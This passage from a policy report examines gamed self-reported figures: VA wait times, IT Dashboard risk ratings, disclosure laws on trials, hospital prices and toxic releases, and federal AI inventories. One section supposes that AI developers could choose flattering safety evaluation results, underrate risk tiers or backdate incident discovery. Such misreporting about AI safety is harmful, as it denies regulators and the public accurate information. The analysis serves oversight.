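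The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (May 2014) reconstructed the waits of 226 new primary care patients in Phoenix.

| First primary care appointment, fiscal year 2013 | VA's data | Inspector general's review |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share waiting more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

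At least a quarter of these patients had received some care in the meantime, for example in the emergency room. Other veterans were missing from the data because waits were counted only from when staff made an appointment or put the veteran on the official list. By August, the investigators had found more than 3,500 people waiting who were not on the list, twice as many as in May. In April, the list had about 1,400 people on it.

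The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), describes how staff produced the low figures. Investigators interviewed 79 employees involved in scheduling. Thirty said that they had entered the wrong desired date, which made the wait appear to be zero days. Eleven had rebooked, or been told to rebook, the same appointment with a later desired date to "fix" waits of more than 14 days. Twenty-eight had handled paper printouts of patients' details, which could sit in a desk for weeks before anyone entered the patient in the system.

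The scandal broke after a retired Phoenix doctor and a colleague who ran one of the clinics came forward, but officials had already received many warnings. The inspector general had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, and GAO had also examined VA's waiting times. VA's regional office reported in January 2012 and again in May 2013 that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules. Also in May 2013, headquarters waived the yearly requirement for hospital directors to certify that they followed those rules. The waiver weakened the checks on reporting, although a director who tolerated false dates might well have signed a false certificate.

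The inspector general opened investigations at 93 sites and found manipulation throughout the health system, not only in Phoenix. A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting. Investigators reviewed 3,409 patients and identified 28 with clinically significant delays linked to access or scheduling, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the delays had caused these deaths.

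VA removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts soon after the interim report, but the data remained unreliable. In reviews from August 2015, the VA Office of Inspector General found continuing problems at six hospitals, including Phoenix. A later audit covered a whole regional network. VA's scheduling data showed 10 percent of new patients there waiting more than 30 days, but auditors put the share at 18 percent. They attributed the gap to wrong dates in about 38 percent of new patients' appointments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA audit finds continued issues with wait times*.

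VA's published waiting list had left out anyone who had been on it for more than 24 months, the patients whose cases looked worst, but the VA Office of Inspector General confirmed that VA had included them since October 2018. *Concerns with Consistency and Transparency in the Calculation and Disclosure* (2022), published by the same office in April 2022, found that VA was still publishing wait times measured from different start dates without clearly telling the public. VA had discussed changes since 2019 without making any, according to Government Executive's *Years After Scandal, the VA Is Still Reporting Misleading Medical Appointment Wait* (2022). VA also used a different calculation to decide who had waited long enough for private care at public expense.

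U.S. Medicine reported that the 2022 auditors found no evidence that anyone had tried to mislead. Careless and inconsistent counting may therefore have replaced deliberate falsification. That would be an improvement in conduct, but it does not show how much more accurate the published wait times had become.

### Risk ratings for computer projects

In June 2009 OMB opened the IT Dashboard, a public website that tracks the government's major computer projects. Each agency's chief information officer rates its projects from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), and the site shows the result as red, yellow or green. Congress wrote the ratings into law in December 2014. By 2016 the site covered more than 770 projects, with $42 billion of planned spending for the following year.

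Nobody's pay depended on the ratings, but a red rating could bring unwelcome attention. Under the 2014 law, an agency and OMB must jointly review any project that has been high risk for four quarters in a row. GAO found in 2012 that the Defense Department considered the likelihood of an OMB review when it set its ratings. Defense had not rated any project red in almost three years, although it later began to do so.

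For GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016), auditors independently rated 95 projects at 15 agencies. Each project was spending at least 80 percent of its budget on development. The auditors relied mainly on the agencies' own risk registers, which list what could go wrong with a project and score each problem by its probability and impact. They also used cost and schedule data and other reports. They then compared their colour ratings with the officers' ratings for April 2015, a month when the audit was only beginning and so was unlikely to have influenced the officers.

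| Agency | Projects | GAO saw less risk | Same | GAO saw more risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 25 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| Transportation | 15 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Commerce | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Health and Human Services | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Social Security | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Homeland Security | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nine others | 21 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 13 | 22 | 60 |

The officers rated the risk lower than GAO did in 63 percent of cases. The Agriculture Department, for instance, gave a green rating to a project whose risk register listed 44 risks, 21 of them with high scores. Officials explained that uncertain funding was a recurring worry that they had always managed before.

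The differences between GAO's ratings and the officers' do not prove that the officers manipulated their ratings on purpose, and GAO did not accuse them of it. Forty of the 95 ratings were out of date. GAO's colour rating matched only five of those 40, compared with 17 of the 55 that agencies had updated that month. Six agencies checked whether a project had a risk plan and an up-to-date risk register, but did not consider the risks listed in the register. Health and Human Services left risk out of its ratings.

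GAO's standard may also have been too strict. Homeland Security officials said project teams sometimes inflate the risk scores in a register to get managers' attention, and Defense said it rates projects against each other because all its major projects are risky. Still, carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, and GAO found more risk than the agencies did in 60 of the 73 cases where their ratings differed.

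Taking a project off the site was a clearer way to avoid a bad rating. GAO reported in 2013 that the Energy Department had reclassified several supercomputers as facilities and the Commerce Department had reclassified its satellite ground systems. Both sets then disappeared from the Dashboard, although GAO considered them plainly computer projects. The two departments disagreed and refused to change the classification.

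GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2013) found 53 of 80 ratings (66 percent) consistent with the evidence, while the 2016 audit found a match for 23 percent. The two audits covered different agencies and projects and used different categories, so they cannot establish decay. Oversight did loosen, however, as OMB began requiring monthly updates in June 2015 but told GAO within a year that it would drop the requirement. GAO's *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations* reports that agencies had fully carried out only 14 of the 2016 audit's 25 recommendations by December 2018.

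### The trade-off between use and gaming

Courty and Marschke explain gaming with a simple model in the volume by Heckman and colleagues. Every action a manager can take uses some resources and affects both the reported figure and the real goal. A manager who wants the reward chooses the actions that raise the figure most for the resources they use, while the public would prefer those that do most for the goal. The reward works well when the same actions do both. Staff who run a programme every day soon learn where the two sets of actions differ, usually before the distant officials who designed the measure.

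This makes it difficult to choose a safe measure in advance. A high employment rate may indicate that a centre trains people well before anyone rewards it. Once it brings in money, the easiest way to raise it may be to choose exit dates carefully, and its link with good training weakens. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Courty and Marschke tested the idea on the job training data and found some evidence that a measure tracked the real goal less closely after it was rewarded.

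Lowering the stakes does not make figures accurate, because officials who expect no consequences from a figure have little reason to get it right, even if they also have little reason to manipulate it. The Dashboard ratings had milder consequences than the job training awards, and many of them were out of date or described paperwork. The contract data reports that agencies send to OMB had even weaker consequences, since OMB had no formal procedure for reviewing them, and most large agencies filed late. VA's waiting-time figures stayed unreliable after the 14-day goal was removed from the performance contracts.

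These cases show that distortion can persist for years while auditors are publishing reports about it. They cannot show how common gaming is, because investigators tend to study programmes where something has gone wrong.

### Can safeguards limit gaming?

A common reply is that designers can keep the benefits of a high-stakes figure by using several measures, checking the figures independently and varying what they sample. The three cases support parts of this argument.

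In 1987 the Labor Department already judged job training centres on seven measures, including wages, costs and the employment of welfare recipients. But all seven depended on the trainee's exit date, so staff who controlled that date could influence every one. Courty and Marschke found that centres also delayed the exits of people who were likely to move to a better-paid job. Extra measures help more when improving one tends to worsen another. The department dropped its cost measure in the early 1990s because it seemed to discourage longer courses. Centres then offered more classroom vocational training, the longest and most expensive kind. Earnings gains fell because this training did the least for earnings, so the cost measure had apparently been limiting a poor use of money.

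Independent checks were much better at revealing gaming than at stopping it. Using only 226 appointments, the Phoenix investigators showed that the average wait was nearly five times the reported one. But VA had already received 18 reports from the investigators' office and had not fixed the problem. Officials can ignore an audit, like any other report, if it has no consequences.

None of the three programmes tried random timing. Courty and Marschke proposed that the Labor Department check each person's employment on a random day within a set period. Centres could then no longer prepare for week 13 and would have to spread their help over the whole period. The idea suits job training, where the main weakness was the fixed measurement date. It would have done less for VA unless auditors also checked patients' records, because VA schedulers were entering false dates on every kind of appointment.

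The job training record is encouraging in one respect, because each change the department made to the timing rules left less room for manipulation. The earlier programme had let centres decide how long to delay an exit, and the 90-day rule limited that delay. Later measures covered months of employment, whereas the first had covered a single day. Courty and Marschke concluded that designers can learn, provided somebody keeps monitoring and pays for the revisions.

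### AI disclosures that resemble the gamed figures

None of these investigations involved an AI company, so applying them to AI is inference. The closest parallels are disclosures in which the developer controls both the test and the result. A developer that chooses its own safety evaluations can decide which version of a model to test, when to test it, and how hard to try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It could report truthfully and still choose the most flattering result, as the training centres did with their exit dates.

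The risk levels that companies assign to their own models, such as OpenAI's risk tiers, resemble the Dashboard ratings. A higher level may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release, so the people who set it have a reason to prefer a lower one. They may also come to rate whether an assessment took place and a mitigation plan exists, when readers want to know how dangerous the model is. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, so a developer could also avoid reporting by reclassifying a large change as a minor update.

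Incident reports share a weakness with VA's waiting times, because the reporting organisation itself records the start date. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. A company that took three weeks to decide whether a strange episode was an incident could record the decision date as the discovery date, and its report would appear to be on time.

Unlike the patients in Phoenix, outsiders can test a released AI model themselves, using questions its developer has not seen, and compare the results with the published ones. They cannot test models that a company uses only internally, or the versions it tested before adding safeguards, so an inspector would need the developer's logs to check those results, just as the VA investigators needed the patients' records.

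## Enforcement when private companies must report

Most of the evidence so far comes from public agencies. It may be a poor guide to AI companies, because a regulator can fine a company for a bad report but cannot fine an agency. If penalties keep reporting honest, AI developers should report much better than agencies do.

Four federal disclosure laws that apply mainly to private organisations allow a test of how enforcement affects reporting. They cover clinical trial results, hospital prices, the ownership of small companies and releases of toxic chemicals. All four authorise substantial fines, but regulators have enforced them very differently.

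### Clinical trial results

In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within one year after researchers finish measuring the main outcome. A sponsor is the company, university or agency responsible for the trial. Regulators did not settle exactly which trials the law covered until 2016, and the first results under their rule came due in January 2018.

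DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), downloaded the whole registry and applied the reporting rule's criteria to every entry. They found 4,209 trials with results due by 16 September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9 percent of these trials on time and for 63.8 percent in total, including late reports. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

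Companies reported trial results on time more often than public bodies did. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4 percent. After adjusting for differences between trials, the odds that a company reported on time were about three times those of a university or other sponsor outside industry and the US government. No fines had been issued, so actual fines cannot explain the difference. Experience probably explains more. Sponsors that ran many trials reported 66 percent on time, compared with 21 percent for those with little experience, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations*. But once a result was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Most companies may comply by routine while a few decide not to report at all.

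The same Oxford team built a public tracker of overdue results. In October 2023 it counted 15,095 of 19,429 trials as reported, or 77.7 percent, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. This looks like solid progress since 2019, but the figure tends to rise as trials get older. In 2019 no result under the new rule was more than about 20 months overdue, while by 2023 some sponsors had had almost six years to catch up. Suppose that sponsors had by then filed all 1,523 results that were missing in 2019. The share they had reported of the trials that came due later would be:

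*(15,095 − 2,686 − 1,523) ÷ (19,429 − 4,209) ≈ 72%*

That is a minimum, and it is higher than the 2019 rate, but many of these later trials had also had more time to report. The on-time rate did not improve, at least at first. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cited estimates that sponsors still missed the deadline for about 60 percent of trials.

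The number of trials with missing results is uncertain. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under it had no reported results (FDA, 2026). The Bennett Institute's FDAAA Compliance Tracker put the figure at 21.5 percent, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting. *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that the registry's staff know which trials the law covers but do not publish the list, so outsiders have to infer it from other data.

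### Large fines that nobody has paid

In 2026 the maximum fine was $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). One overdue trial could therefore cost its sponsor about $5.5 million a year, more than five times California's maximum for a single violation of its AI law.

The FDA has never imposed this fine. The agency usually begins with a warning letter called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does not respond adequately, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act before risking a fine. The FDA issued the first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By July 2026, the table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices and no penalties.

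The FDA has become more active, however. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained all 58 pre-notices sent from 2013 to April 2021, or about seven a year. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, put the total at 232 five years later, so the FDA had sent about 35 a year since 2021. This is the opposite of decay, but the agency believes that more than 3,000 trials may be missing results. At 35 pre-notices a year, it would need more than 80 years to send one for each trial.

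Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. The agency refused, explaining that no software could reliably identify the trials the law covers, so its staff had to read confidential files on each one (FDA, 2024). To impose a fine, it would have to gather evidence and witnesses and might face a hearing and several appeals. It agreed to publish its pre-notices and had already put all the earlier ones online in December 2023.

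The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, can withhold grants from sponsors who do not report trial results. Federal auditors examined 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020, including some that NIH ran itself. Researchers had reported 35 on time, 12 late and 25 not at all, according to Endpoints News' *NIH failed to verify clinical trial results were reported on time*. Of the 37 researchers who reported late or not at all, 21 began another NIH-funded trial before submitting the overdue results, TranspariMED noted. Since October 2021, NIH's computer system has blocked a grantee's annual progress report unless it includes proof that the grantee has registered and reported its trials, according to a later article by TranspariMED. An automatic block needs no lawyers and reaches every grantee, so it may be more effective than a large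 fine that officials hesitate to impose.

### Whether warnings and publicity work

Ramachandran and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 57 sponsors who received a pre-notice about missing results had submitted them by August 2021. Those who submitted after the letter took a median of about three weeks, which suggests that the letters prompted many of these reports. But the study had no comparison group, and the FDA chose the recipients, so some may have been about to report anyway. Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, studied 32 cases and found that sponsors reported sooner when the FDA wrote sooner, but this correlation doesn't show that earlier letters caused earlier reports.

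Two randomised trials provide better evidence, though neither involved a penalty. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes both. In 2014 Maruani and colleagues randomly chose which investigators to remind by email to post their results. Six months later, 24 percent of the trials in the email group had results, compared with 14 percent in the control group. In the German registry study, 11 percent of the researchers who received an email completed an unfinished registration within five weeks, compared with 4 percent of those who did not. TranspariMED reported that this study divided 756 unfinished entries among three groups.

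In both trials, most researchers ignored the reminder. A pre-notice may well have a stronger effect, since it comes from a regulator and mentions fines. But the difference between 24 and 90 percent does not measure that effect, because the two letters went to different kinds of sponsor and Ramachandran and colleagues waited longer before counting.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages about missing results to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. If these worked as well as the 2014 emails, they would produce about 300 extra results from the 3,000 trials within six months. TranspariMED also expects hundreds, and its founder, Till Bruckner, thinks the messages will reduce the number of cases that FDA staff must check by hand. Christopher Morten, a law professor who worked on the UAEM petition, feared that the effort would be more symbolic than substantive. The FDA could have tested whether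 the messages worked by writing to a random half of the sponsors first and comparing the two halves.

UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026 at 39 sponsors that UAEM had pressed to report. Some sponsors improved and others got worse. Without a comparison group, a change this small could have happened without UAEM's pressure.

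Publicity has had clearer effects elsewhere, but usually alongside other pressure. In Europe, campaigners used a public tracker of missing trial results to lobby politicians, who then pressed universities to report. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* credits the later improvement in reporting to the combination of the law, the tracker and media attention.

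A study of drinking water came closer to isolating the effect of publicity. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to report their violations to customers each year, and the larger ones have had to mail the report. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared Massachusetts utilities before and after the change and estimated that mailing the reports reduced violations by 30 to 44 percent. Utilities test their own water, so part of the drop could come from more careful sampling. The study also measured the utilities' conduct, not whether their reports were complete.

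The kind of enforcement needed also depends on why reports are missing. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced the 2026 messages, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold, who work on FDA law, blame most lapses on missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. If they are right, reminders should fix many cases and fines would add little. But a company hiding a failed trial will need a stronger reason to publish than a reminder.

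### Hospital prices

Hospitals have had to post their prices online since January 2021. Each must publish a machine-readable file of the prices it has negotiated with every insurer, and a simpler list of prices for at least 300 services that patients can book in advance. In 2022, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces the rule, raised the maximum annual fine from $110,000 to more than $2 million, according to Advisory Board (2024).

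Hospital compliance rose around the time the fine increased. CMS officials estimated that 27 percent of hospitals fully complied in February 2021 and 70 percent in November 2022, according to GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024). The higher fine may have helped, but hospitals also had almost two years to learn a complicated new rule.

The health department's inspector general independently examined the websites of 100 hospitals between January and March 2023, a year after the fine rose, and found that 37 did not comply. HHS OIG's *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule* estimated from this sample that 46 percent of 5,879 hospitals were breaking the rule. The implied compliance rate of 54 percent is well below the 70 percent that CMS officials had estimated a few months earlier. The two figures cannot show a decline, because CMS and the inspector general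 used different methods and a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error.

CMS raised the fine in a way that would allow a better test. It tied the new maximum to the number of beds but kept the old limit of $300 a day for hospitals with 30 beds or fewer. Researchers could compare these hospitals with slightly larger ones before and after 2022, but they would need to account for other differences, such as small hospitals often having fewer staff to prepare the files.

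CMS has used its powers far more than the FDA. GAO counted 1,287 enforcement actions from 2021 to 2023, 851 of them in 2023. Only 14 hospitals had to pay a fine, for a total of just over $4 million. If about 2,700 hospitals were breaking the rule, as the inspector general's estimate suggests, the fines averaged roughly $1,500 per hospital over three years. By the penalty calculation set out earlier, a hospital with no other reason to comply would have been better off ignoring the rule. AHIP's *‘Almost half’ of Hospitals Failing to Comply with Price Transparency Law* (2024) quotes a Modern Healthcare report that some hospitals would rather pay the fines than comply. AHIP represents insurers, which negotiate against hospitals and would like to see their prices.

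CMS fines hospitals only if they do not correct their problems in time after a warning, so rare fines do not necessarily mean that enforcement failed. Most of the hospitals it contacted probably fixed enough to satisfy it. The larger problem was that CMS contacted too few hospitals. The inspector general blamed weak oversight and a lack of staff for reviews, according to Healthcare Dive.

CMS also checked whether a hospital had filled in the required fields, not whether the prices were right. Users told GAO about knee replacements listed at more than $1 million. From 2024 CMS required hospitals to use a standard format and to affirm that their data were complete and accurate, the same kind of self-certification that worked poorly for federal spending data. CMS officials said they could not check every hospital, so GAO suggested they consider testing a random sample or concentrating on the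 riskiest cases. The department agreed to assess the data's quality.

Data companies clean up hospitals' price files and sell the results to insurers and employers, who can use them to bargain. These buyers have money at stake, as investors do with company accounts, so hospital price reporting may have the organised users that Fung and colleagues consider essential. The files seem less useful to patients, for whom Congress also intended them.

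### The owners of small companies

The Corporate Transparency Act had the harshest penalties and collapsed the fastest. Criminals often hide money behind companies that do no real business, so in January 2021 Congress passed the act to make most small companies tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. Wilful failure to report could lead to fines of $500 a day and up to two years in prison. Reporting began in January 2024, and the Treasury expected more than 32 million companies to file in the first year.

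Small-business groups sued, and in December 2024, weeks before the deadline for existing companies, a federal judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide. The deadline moved several times as higher courts intervened. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the penalties against US citizens or American companies. Later that month it issued a rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, and they made up far less than 1 percent of the companies originally covered.

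Less than 15 months after reporting began, enforcement of a criminal law had therefore ended for almost everyone it covered, although Congress had not voted to repeal it. This is the clearest case of decay among the four laws. It happened because the administration decided that the burden on small businesses was too great, not because companies filed worse reports.

The law had few defenders because few people could use the reports. They went into a confidential database for law enforcement, so newspapers and researchers could not use them or see which were missing. Police and anti-corruption groups wanted the information, but millions of business owners bore the cost of reporting it.

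### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory has lasted much longer. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each site, and about 21,000 sites now report. In the 1990s the EPA nearly doubled the list of chemicals and added industries such as mining and electricity generation.

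Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half in the first decade or so of the Toxics Release Inventory. Investors reacted to the figures, at least at first. *Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose share prices fell most when their figures became public later cut their reported emissions more than others in the same industry. This suggests that publicity pushed them to act, although the heaviest polluters may also have had the cheapest cuts to make.

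Some of the reported reductions were not real, because a new estimating method or definition can lower a factory's total without lowering its pollution. Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller, in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998), traced a large part of the reductions they examined to factories that had reclassified on-site recycling so that they no longer had to report it. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared the reported figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured ones. The real decline was probably smaller than the reported one, but neither study gives a reliable estimate of the difference for the whole inventory.

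Some factories failed to report despite the heavy fines. In an early study of Minnesota factories, Brehm and Hamilton (1996) found that ignorance of the rules explained missing reports better than deliberate evasion did. Wicks and Clissold say something similar about clinical trials.

Political support has protected the inventory. In December 2006 the EPA let more factories file a short form that left out the amounts they released. States sued, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. The inventory's readers, including state governments, local campaigners and journalists, noticed the loss, whereas the reports on company owners had no comparable readership.

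### How the four laws compare

| Law | Who reports | Can outsiders spot a missing report? | Main supporters | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Sponsors of more than 19,000 trials due by 2023 | Mostly, but they must infer which trials the law covers | Researchers, patient groups | Eight formal notices, no fines |
| Hospital prices | About 6,000 to 7,000 hospitals | Yes, on the hospital's website | Insurers, employers, data firms | 14 fines by the end of 2023 |
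| Company owners | More than 32 million companies at first | No | Police, anti-corruption groups | Treasury exempted nearly all |
| Toxic releases | About 21,000 sites | Partly, if they know which chemicals a site handles | States, local groups, journalists | Heavy fines possible, few checks on amounts |

The size of the maximum penalty does not predict how well these laws worked. The ownership law carried a possible prison sentence and lasted barely a year, while the toxic inventory has survived for decades with little checking of its figures. Under all the surviving laws, outsiders can see at least some of the gaps and have a reason to complain about them. Four laws are too few to prove a pattern, and the toxic inventory is also older than the others.

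Support for enforcement also depends on who is in charge. Makary had left office by June 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), so a successor will decide whether the sponsors who ignored the FDA's messages face consequences.

### A market of about a dozen developers

Perhaps a dozen companies train the most advanced AI models, so a regulator would avoid some of the worst problems in these four cases. The FDA has to choose among thousands of trials, and CMS could not staff enough reviews. An AI official could read every company's safety framework in a few weeks and call any company whose report was late. The regulator could also test whether the published information is true, which CMS did not do.

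Frontier developers also resemble the experienced trial sponsors that usually reported on time. They have lawyers and compliance staff, and journalists and rival companies watch every release. A missing transparency report would probably attract attention within days. Companies near California's threshold will be harder to track because it depends on how much computing a developer has used, which outsiders often cannot see, just as they cannot see the list of covered trials. Enforcing the state's broader training-data law will be more like policing thousands of trial sponsors.

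Having only a small number of companies to regulate also has drawbacks. Wilson's argument about lobbying implies that a dozen rich companies can organise against a rule much more easily than millions of small ones, and even the small ones got the ownership law suspended. A regulator may also hesitate to take on a company that can afford years of litigation, or whose cooperation it needs to understand the technology. If one developer in a dozen stops reporting, the public may lose information about some of the most capable models, which usually matters more than one missing trial result.

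Enforcement is weakest for incident reports. Sponsors of clinical trials must register a trial near its start, long before the results are due, so regulators can see from the registry which results are missing. AI incidents aren't registered in advance, so if a developer decides not to report one, the state won't know to send a warning letter unless an employee or an outside researcher speaks up.

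## Audits and studies of earlier AI disclosure rules

Researchers and auditors have tested some of the older AI disclosure rules. The longest record covers the US government's own use of AI. In December 2020, President Trump ordered most federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The first inventories were due in March 2022, and Congress wrote the requirement into law that December.

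### Federal agencies' inventories of their own AI

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched for the inventories in October and November 2022, more than six months after the deadline. The Stanford researchers started from a government directory of agencies and removed the military, intelligence and independent regulatory bodies that the order exempted, leaving 220 agencies and sub-agencies. For each one, they tried the web address where the inventory should have been, searched the web and the agency's own site, and checked a central government library. They found no inventory for 168 (76 percent).

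That figure probably overstates non-compliance, because agencies without any AI had nothing to list, and neither the order nor the official guidance explained whether they still had to file an empty inventory. The researchers therefore checked the 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier survey had identified as using or testing AI by 2019. Twenty-three of these, or 47 percent, had no inventory.

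The inventories that agencies did publish had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection ran a public website about the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, but did not list the system. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices, but another office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. The housing department reported no AI, although the earlier survey had found some there.

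The search may have prompted some agencies to report. After the Stanford group released its results in December 2022, at least eight agencies either posted an inventory or declared that they had nothing to list. One of them, the Small Business Administration, declared that it had nothing to list, which later turned out to be wrong.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 made mistakes or left out required details, such as whether a system was still in planning. Two listed technology that they later decided was not AI. Nine included research projects that they should have left out, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully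 comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports*.

Agencies blamed staff errors and differing interpretations of the guidance. Officials at Veterans Affairs said they had used their own terms for each project's stage because the choices on the official template did not fit and there was no "other" option. These explanations plausibly account for badly completed entries but not for missing ones, which GAO's test could easily overlook because it mainly checked the uses that agencies had chosen to report.

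GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their AI inventories. In 2024 it reviewed newer inventories from Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and found that both still lacked required information. By July 2025 agencies had carried out only four of the original audit's 35 recommendations, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and none of the four concerned an inventory.

### What the growing totals measure

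The number of AI uses that federal agencies report has risen quickly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 21 reporting agencies in the 2023 round and 41 in the 2025 round. The 41 reported more than 3,600 uses, 69 percent more than a year earlier and five times the 2023 total. Agencies are certainly using more AI, but some of the increase came from clearer instructions and some from changes in what agencies chose to count.

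| Uses reported | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 375 | 33 | 18 | 425 |
| Energy Department | 45 | 178 | 79 | 340 |

NASA's reporting appeared to collapse between 2022 and 2024. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the 2025 jump did not reflect a major change in the agency's use of AI. NASA had started listing research and development projects that it had previously left out. Without NASA, the government-wide total would have grown by about 50 percent. The 2023 and 2024 figures in the table come from a later GAO comparison, and no two of the four rounds used exactly the same rules.

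Agencies must also identify the riskiest uses in their inventories. In 2024 the Biden administration had them flag any system that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 the Trump administration narrowed this to systems that were "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of these, 175 kept their high-risk label and eight gained one. Another 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement systems at the Justice Department.

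For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, because most risky systems advise a person who then decides. Agencies also had a reason to prefer the lower label, because by April 2026 they had to apply a set of safeguards to every high-impact use or end it. Several agencies changed their inventories around that deadline, some by adding details and others by removing the high-impact label. The Energy Department had once kept its supercomputers off the IT Dashboard in a similar way, by reclassifying them as facilities. But an agency could also have removed a label because it looked more carefully and found the label was wrong.

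Reports were incomplete even for the uses that kept the label. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some required information about how the agency was managing risks. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs, which has more of these systems than any other agency, had described its safeguards in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. This is the closest thing to decay in the inventories, because the same agency gave less information about the same kind of system a year later. But it rests on the reading of one expert, who had helped design the earlier rules.

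Some of the most common AI in government may not appear as separate entries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify on a form that they use certain common commercial products, without describing each use, unless the use is high-impact. OMB considered individual reports on these products impracticable. That is probably right for an email program with an AI feature, but staff can use a chatbot for almost anything. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Some agencies also published a separate list of commercial products.

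Agencies did much better at publishing a later, related plan. In November 2022 the Stanford researchers found that only five of 41 agencies had published a plan for regulating AI that was due in May 2021, and the Energy Department's plan had "None" written in every section. Stanford HAI's follow-up, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, found that 19 of the 24 largest agencies met the deadline to publish a plan for complying with OMB's AI rules, and the other five published theirs within several weeks. The two plans covered different things, and the later ones varied a good deal in detail, so this is evidence only that agencies got better at filing.

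### The Small Business Administration's missing years

The Small Business Administration did not publish an inventory until 12 March 2026, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*. The White House had already moved the final deadline for that round from December to 28 January because of a government shutdown.

GAO found that the agency's inventories for 2021 to 2023 were missing because officials believed it had no AI to report. It had in fact adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but nobody had asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer. In 2024 the agency improved its process by sending a form to all its offices, and it identified 21 uses of AI. It said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it did not. Officials could not tell the auditors why, or whether the agency had sent the list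 to OMB, because the staff responsible had left and there was no record of the key decisions.

In March 2025 the agency paused all its AI projects for a review. The inventory it finally published listed seven uses, all from 2025 and at an early stage. GAO recommended that the agency write down who is responsible for the inventory and how to produce it. The agency agreed, and a House bill would require it to carry out the recommendation and submit a plan within 45 days.

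The agency's reporting started weakly, with its first inventory four years late, and then improved. Although its inventories for 2021 to 2023 were missing, the agency did have AI, and its own declaration was also wrong. Only auditors who could question staff and see internal lists found the 21 uses.

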